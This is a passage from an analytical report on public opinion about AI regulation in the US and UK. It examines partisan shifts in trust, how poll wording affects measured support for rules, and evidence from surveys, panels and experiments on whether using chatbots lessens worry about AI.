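| US companies: all adults | 59% | 59% |
| – Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| – Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The party figures include independents who lean towards each party. The 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents, and with samples of about that size, sampling error would not readily produce the five-point rise in the total. That rise combines larger shifts in opposite directions. Scepticism of the government fell nine points among Republicans and rose twenty points among Democrats, who became the more sceptical party.

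The obvious explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the 2024 survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, had been back in office for a year by the next survey. People tend to trust a government run by their own party, regardless of its AI policy.

The results for companies suggest that this explains the Democrats' answers better than the Republicans'. Republican distrust of companies fell by seven points, almost as much as distrust of the government (nine), which looks more like a general easing of worry about AI. Among Democrats, distrust of companies rose by only six points while distrust of the government rose by twenty, so most of the change seems specific to the government. The comparison is rough because leading technology executives have had close, well-publicised dealings with the Trump administration, and people's views of the companies and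 the government may be hard to separate.

Falling confidence in the government is weak evidence about support for regulation, because people who want tough rules and people who want none could have given the same answer. Some of the 67% may expect the government to do too much, some may expect it to do too little, and some may think it incompetent.

No British series measures confidence in the government to regulate AI, but the UK tracker includes a broader question about trust. The share of online respondents who generally trusted the government to act in their best interest rose from 31% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Fieldwork in 2024 started eleven days after a general election that brought a new party to power, so the rise probably had little to do with technology. In the same survey, 67% trusted regulators. This higher trust may be why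 an independent regulator, rather than ministers, is such a popular choice in Britain for controlling AI.

### How firm is the support?

Questions about regulation often mention a benefit but no cost, and such questions tend to produce the largest majorities. In the second Ada-Turing wave, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This result shows that people accept the principle, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a law that made a popular product more expensive or unavailable.

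Support can survive a stated drawback, as Gallup's result suggests. In the Ada-Turing survey, respondents were told that AI might make decisions faster and more accurately than humans but that it might not always be possible to explain them. Only 10% in the first wave and 8% in the second thought that accuracy mattered more than an explanation. In the second wave, 62% said that an explanation should always accompany a decision, including people who wanted humans to make the decisions. Respondents had to give up some accuracy in principle but were not told how much, and they might well choose differently in a specific case, such as when waiting for a cancer diagnosis.

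Opinion was much more evenly split in a British poll that described the trade-off differently. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) reports that 43% wanted to move responsibly even if that meant moving more slowly, while 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. The gap is 4 points, compared with 71 in Gallup's survey. Differences between the two countries may explain some of this, but wording is likely to matter more. Gallup asked people to weigh speed against safety rules, whereas the British question gave an attractive reason for speed, staying at the frontier, and mentioned responsibility, which is vague, instead of rules.

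The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, also found that 56% of respondents wanted policymakers to be cautious about creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. As reported, the question included a reason to be cautious but no reason to act quickly.

By contrast, *UK Compass*, a report on another British poll, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10% were confident in voluntary industry guidelines. It calls this "a settled consensus waiting for the policy to catch up", which is more advocacy than a polling result. It also reports that people favoured regulation by between three to one and seven to one on "the four clearest trade-offs". Selecting the clearest results makes support look firmer than it would across all of them, and opinion was close to balanced on digital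 ID and on sharing health service data.

The 56% and the 85% can both be true. If they applied to the same population at the same time, at least 41% of people (85 plus 56, minus 100) would want stronger laws and want politicians to write them carefully, which is a sensible view. Each organisation asked about the part of that view that supported its own position.

It is harder to say how much the sponsor itself matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute is not neutral either. In its *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), associate director Octavia Field Reid used the survey to criticise the government for failing to legislate. But the institute used a probability panel and published its questionnaire and data, so readers can check its work. The sponsor's influence probably comes mainly through the choice of questions and headlines. A fair test would randomly split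 one sample in half and give each half the wording one side prefers, to separate the effect of wording from differences in who answered.

In 2023 the UK tracker came closer to testing a real choice by showing people pairs of scenarios and asking which they preferred. The scenarios varied in what the AI was used for, its benefits and its risks. About half the respondents saw the risks alone, and the rest saw each risk with a safeguard, such as a promise to keep personal information secure. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that most risks had less influence on people's choices when paired with a safeguard. But what the AI was used for accounted for more than 60% of the choices in both groups, while the risks accounted for about 24%.

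In a similar experiment in 2024 about sharing personal data, participants gave safeguards even less weight. Safeguards accounted for 15% of their choices, compared with more than 70% for the organisations sharing and receiving the data. This suggests that many people judge a use of AI or data by its purpose and by who is behind it, and considerably less by the rules that govern it. It does not show that they are indifferent to regulation, because the scenarios had no option to refuse altogether.

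The tracker also asks people to choose up to three areas in which governments should manage AI carefully. Fewer people chose healthcare, the police and social care in 2024 than in 2022, while more chose banking and finance, self-driving cars and welfare benefits. Healthcare remained the most common choice, at 29% in both 2023 and 2024. (The size of its earlier fall is unclear, because the 2023 report describes a change from 31% to 29% as four points.)

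The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit suggests that the falls may reflect growing confidence in how some public services govern AI. The question is a poor test of that because people can choose only three areas. If more people choose self-driving cars, fewer may choose the police, even if nobody has become more relaxed about AI in policing. For the same reason, the answers can't show whether demand for regulation rose or fell overall.

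Few people treat AI as a leading political issue. Only 2% did in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2022 survey, and 6% of American voters did in Jain's 2026 survey. The two questions are too different to show whether the issue has grown in importance, but both figures are far smaller than the majorities that support regulation. *UK Compass* reports that British supporters of regulation are more likely to vote than its opponents are. This gives politicians a reason to consider supporters' views, but it doesn't mean that AI decides their vote. Most people would probably support a law on AI if a pollster asked, but very few seem likely to change parties to get one.

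## Whether using AI makes people more or less worried

People who use AI regularly worry about it less than people who don't, but much of that gap probably existed before they started using it. In experiments, a short session with a chatbot has made people's answers more favourable to AI on some questions and had no effect on others. The effect is probably too small to notice in national polls, which show that use of ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023 while concern has stayed level or risen.

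### Hearing of AI, claiming to understand it and using it

Surveys measure familiarity with AI by asking whether people have heard of it, understand it or use it, and the results can differ widely. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked 1,488 Swiss adults about ChatGPT in summer 2023. They found that 96% had heard of it, 45% had tried it and 15% used it regularly.

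Understanding is the hardest to measure, because most surveys ask people to rate their own. In the UK tracker's 2024 wave, 71% of online respondents told the former Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that they could explain AI at least partly. But 71% also said they knew little or nothing about how developers use data to train it, so at least four in ten gave both answers. Both can be true, because someone can say what AI does without knowing how it works, so people who say they understand AI may not know much about it.

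"Using AI" can also mean different things. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily, while 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. At least 11% of adults therefore read AI summaries but didn't use chatbots.

### Use rose, but worry did not fall

According to Pew, the share of all American adults who had used ChatGPT was 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Through 2025, Pew asked a single question about ChatGPT, and only of people who had heard of it. In 2026 the question also covered other chatbots, which may account for some of the ten-point rise from 2025. Over the same years, the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%.

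In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose by eight points. Both shares rose in every age group.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where they surveyed separate samples in early 2022 and in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as diagnosing a patient, granting a loan or releasing a prisoner. On average across the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Experience with a chatbot did not prevent this shift in the population as a whole. But people could reasonably enjoy using a chatbot and still object to AI deciding whether to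 release a prisoner.

These trends can't show how using AI affects an individual's worry about it, because much else happened in the same years. A hypothetical example shows how large an effect might be. Suppose 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried about AI. If 18% of adults use it, 56.4% of all adults are worried (0.18 × 40 + 0.82 × 60). If using AI lowers worry, so that new users become as calm as earlier ones, raising use to 44% cuts the total to 51.2%.

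The gap might instead be only a selection effect, where less worried people took up AI first and using it changed nobody's opinion. The total would then stay at 56.4% however many people used AI.

Worry did not fall by five points in Pew's surveys, which would have detected a drop that large. The evidence against a smaller effect is weaker. In the example, worry would fall by 3.2 points between 2023 and 2025, when the wording of the ChatGPT question did not change. Pew's measure fell by two points, and the margin of error on that change is about two points. Something else, such as growing fear for jobs, could also have raised worry and hidden a calming effect.

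The two explanations imply different gaps between users and non-users as more people start using AI. If use lowers worry, the gap in the example stays at 20 points. If the gap is only a selection effect and the newcomers are as worried as other non-users, the worried share of users rises from 40% to nearly 52%, and the gap shrinks to about 8 points. A pollster could test this by asking the same question about worry every year and publishing the results separately for users and non-users.

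### Comparing users with non-users

In Britain, regular users of AI chatbots are more positive about them. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), people who used chatbots at least weekly scored 19 points higher than everyone else, after adjustment for age, gender, education and political orientation.

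Regular users also had about a third of the odds of other respondents of being worried about chatbots' risks (an odds ratio of 0.35). Overall, 70% of respondents were worried. If we ignore the controls, these figures suggest that most regular users were still worried, at roughly 63% compared with 83% of the others.

The sample limits what this comparison can show. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. They cite an Ipsos study for the BBC that found the figure for Britain was 58% in 2026. About three-quarters of the people they compared with regular users had therefore tried a chatbot but used it less than weekly. Some of those people may rarely use chatbots because they distrust them, which would mean worry reduced use rather than use reducing worry.

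The UK tracker shows the same pattern. In 2024, people less able to explain AI were less likely to expect it to have a positive effect on society or themselves, even after the analysts controlled for differences such as age and education. People who did not use chatbots at work worried more about jobs.

Age complicates the picture. Americans under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66%, and also the most likely to expect harm:

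| Expect AI's impact over the next 20 years to be negative | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 48% | 39% | 37% |
| On them personally | 37% | 30% | 28% |

These figures from Gottfried and colleagues don't show that using chatbots makes young people more worried. Young users may still be less worried than young non-users, while young people in general may have more reason to worry, such as having most of their working lives ahead of them. Enock and Margetts's results are consistent with this explanation, since each extra decade of age was associated with 12% lower odds of worry when use was held constant.

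People who say they know a lot about AI are not always less worried about it. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. If a tenth of the roughly 1,100 respondents said they knew that much, the margin of error on the 49% would be at least 9 points. Age may also explain part of the gap, because young people are more likely both to say they understand AI and to worry about extinction.

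Hearing about AI explains even less of the rise in concern than using it does. In Pew's surveys, concern rose in 2023 both among people who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard only a little. The share who had heard a lot grew by seven percentage points. Even if all of these additional people had gone from unconcerned to concerned because they heard more, they would account for only half of that year's rise.

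Most studies of AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it, compare students at a single point in time. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, measured positive and negative attitudes separately because someone can find AI useful and still fear its consequences. Trainees with higher literacy had more positive attitudes. Literacy was linked to negative attitudes indirectly, through anxiety. More literate trainees were less anxious about AI, and less anxious trainees viewed it less negatively.

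*Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* found that using AI was weakly associated with lower anxiety about it among nursing students (a correlation of −0.19). Use accounted for less than 4% of the variation in anxiety, and AI education made no significant difference. These figures need some caution because the study reports an average score of 25.7 for fear of job replacement on a scale with a stated maximum of 25.

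### Following the same people

Few studies have followed the same people as they took up AI. In the most informative one, *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) asked 5,899 people in Denmark in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. By 2024, 20% had used ChatGPT. The first survey came before ChatGPT's release, so it shows what later users thought before they tried it.

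| | Later used ChatGPT | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,195 | 4,704 |
| 2022: benefits outweigh risks | 62% | 35% |
| 2022: unsure | 19% | 43% |
| Of those unsure in 2022, saw net benefits by 2024 | 29% | 14% |

The 27-point gap in the second row is a selection effect, since none of these people had yet used ChatGPT. The last row is the best evidence that using it changed people's minds. Among people who had been unsure, users had about three times the odds of non-users of moving to a favourable view rather than staying unsure (odds ratio 3.21), after adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes.

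But only 19% of later users had been unsure, so a 15-point difference among them adds about three points to the favourable share of all users, far less than the 27 points they started with. Among people with a settled opinion, users were less likely than non-users to become unsure, which would also have preserved some favourable views. The researchers found no sign that use turned critics into supporters.

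Even the three points may not be entirely due to using ChatGPT. People who tried it between the surveys may already have been warming to AI, or may have read different news about it. The sample was also unusual, with most members in their sixties, about half with diabetes, and only 13% of the ChatGPT users using it often. Across the whole sample, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%, so opinion became more negative overall despite any reassurance from use.

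Opinion of ChatGPT improved slightly in a Dutch panel during 2023, when American concern about AI jumped. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) asked the same people up to four times between January and October whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse. Their answers became more positive by about 0.07 standard deviations per survey, and exposure to positive or negative news about ChatGPT had no measurable effect on them. The study did not test whether people who used ChatGPT changed more than people who didn't. It suggests that opinion of one product can improve while worry about AI in general does not ease, though the Dutch and American results may also reflect differences between the two countries.

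Both negative and positive attitudes to AI weakened in a much smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17, or about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, and their score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. Over the same period, they rated themselves as more dependent on AI. Perhaps they felt less strongly about AI because it had become ordinary to them. But the study had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't show that using AI caused either fall.

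### Experiments with chatbots

Experiments avoid the selection effect by randomly assigning who uses AI. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults through YouGov in July 2023. All had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

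People encouraged to use AI were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see it as beneficial. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Their fear of losing their own jobs did not change on average, but their support for government retraining programmes increased.

The results differed by education. Among people without a degree, 14% of those told to use ChatGPT expected to lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 6% of the control group. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%. These groups are small and the researchers compared many of them, so the result needs repeating, but it is still a reason to doubt that using ChatGPT reassures everyone.

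The participants answered right after a session that typically lasted about half an hour, and the effect may have faded within days. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the experiment, adds that the results reflect an early stage of AI. Few workplaces had adopted it widely in mid-2023, and people may feel more at risk as more employers adopt it.

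Even if the shift of 7 to 10 points were permanent and applied to every new American user, the growth in ChatGPT use from 18% to 44% would lower the national share who see a serious threat by only 1.8 to 2.6 points. That is about the margin of error for a change between two Pew surveys. The experiment's result could therefore hold for individuals while the national share looked flat, or even rose if other events worried people more.

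Giving people information about technology has had mixed effects on their views. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, described by Haslberger and colleagues, information about the risks of technological change increased support for slowing it down. In Zhang's experiments, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risks but not the policies they wanted. Both studies concerned automation in general rather than chatbots, and reading about a risk is quite different from using a tool that works.

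### Worry about the tool and worry about society

Using a chatbot might make people less afraid of it without reducing their wider fears about AI. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues tested this in April 2023 with 220 people, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, 2025). Those who did were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more and became more realistic about its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative areas. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

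With only 220 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on those wider fears. If the two groups were equal in size, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Haslberger and colleagues had nearly five times as many participants and did find less fear of a threat to humanity. So using AI can calm people about more than the tool itself, although its effects on wider fears seem less reliable.

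Pew's 2026 survey shows that people can find chatbots useful and still expect AI to harm society. Among all American adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% used chatbots, about six in ten users must have found them helpful. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 16% who expected a positive one. The gap was much narrower for AI's effect on them personally, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive.

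By contrast, British people who are rarely online are more pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than on society. In the UK tracker's 2024 telephone survey of this group, 51% expected AI to affect them badly, while 34% expected it to be bad for society. They may fear that others will benefit while they struggle with an automated phone line or a form they can't complete. Trying a chatbot might ease some of that fear, but so might keeping staff available to answer the phone.
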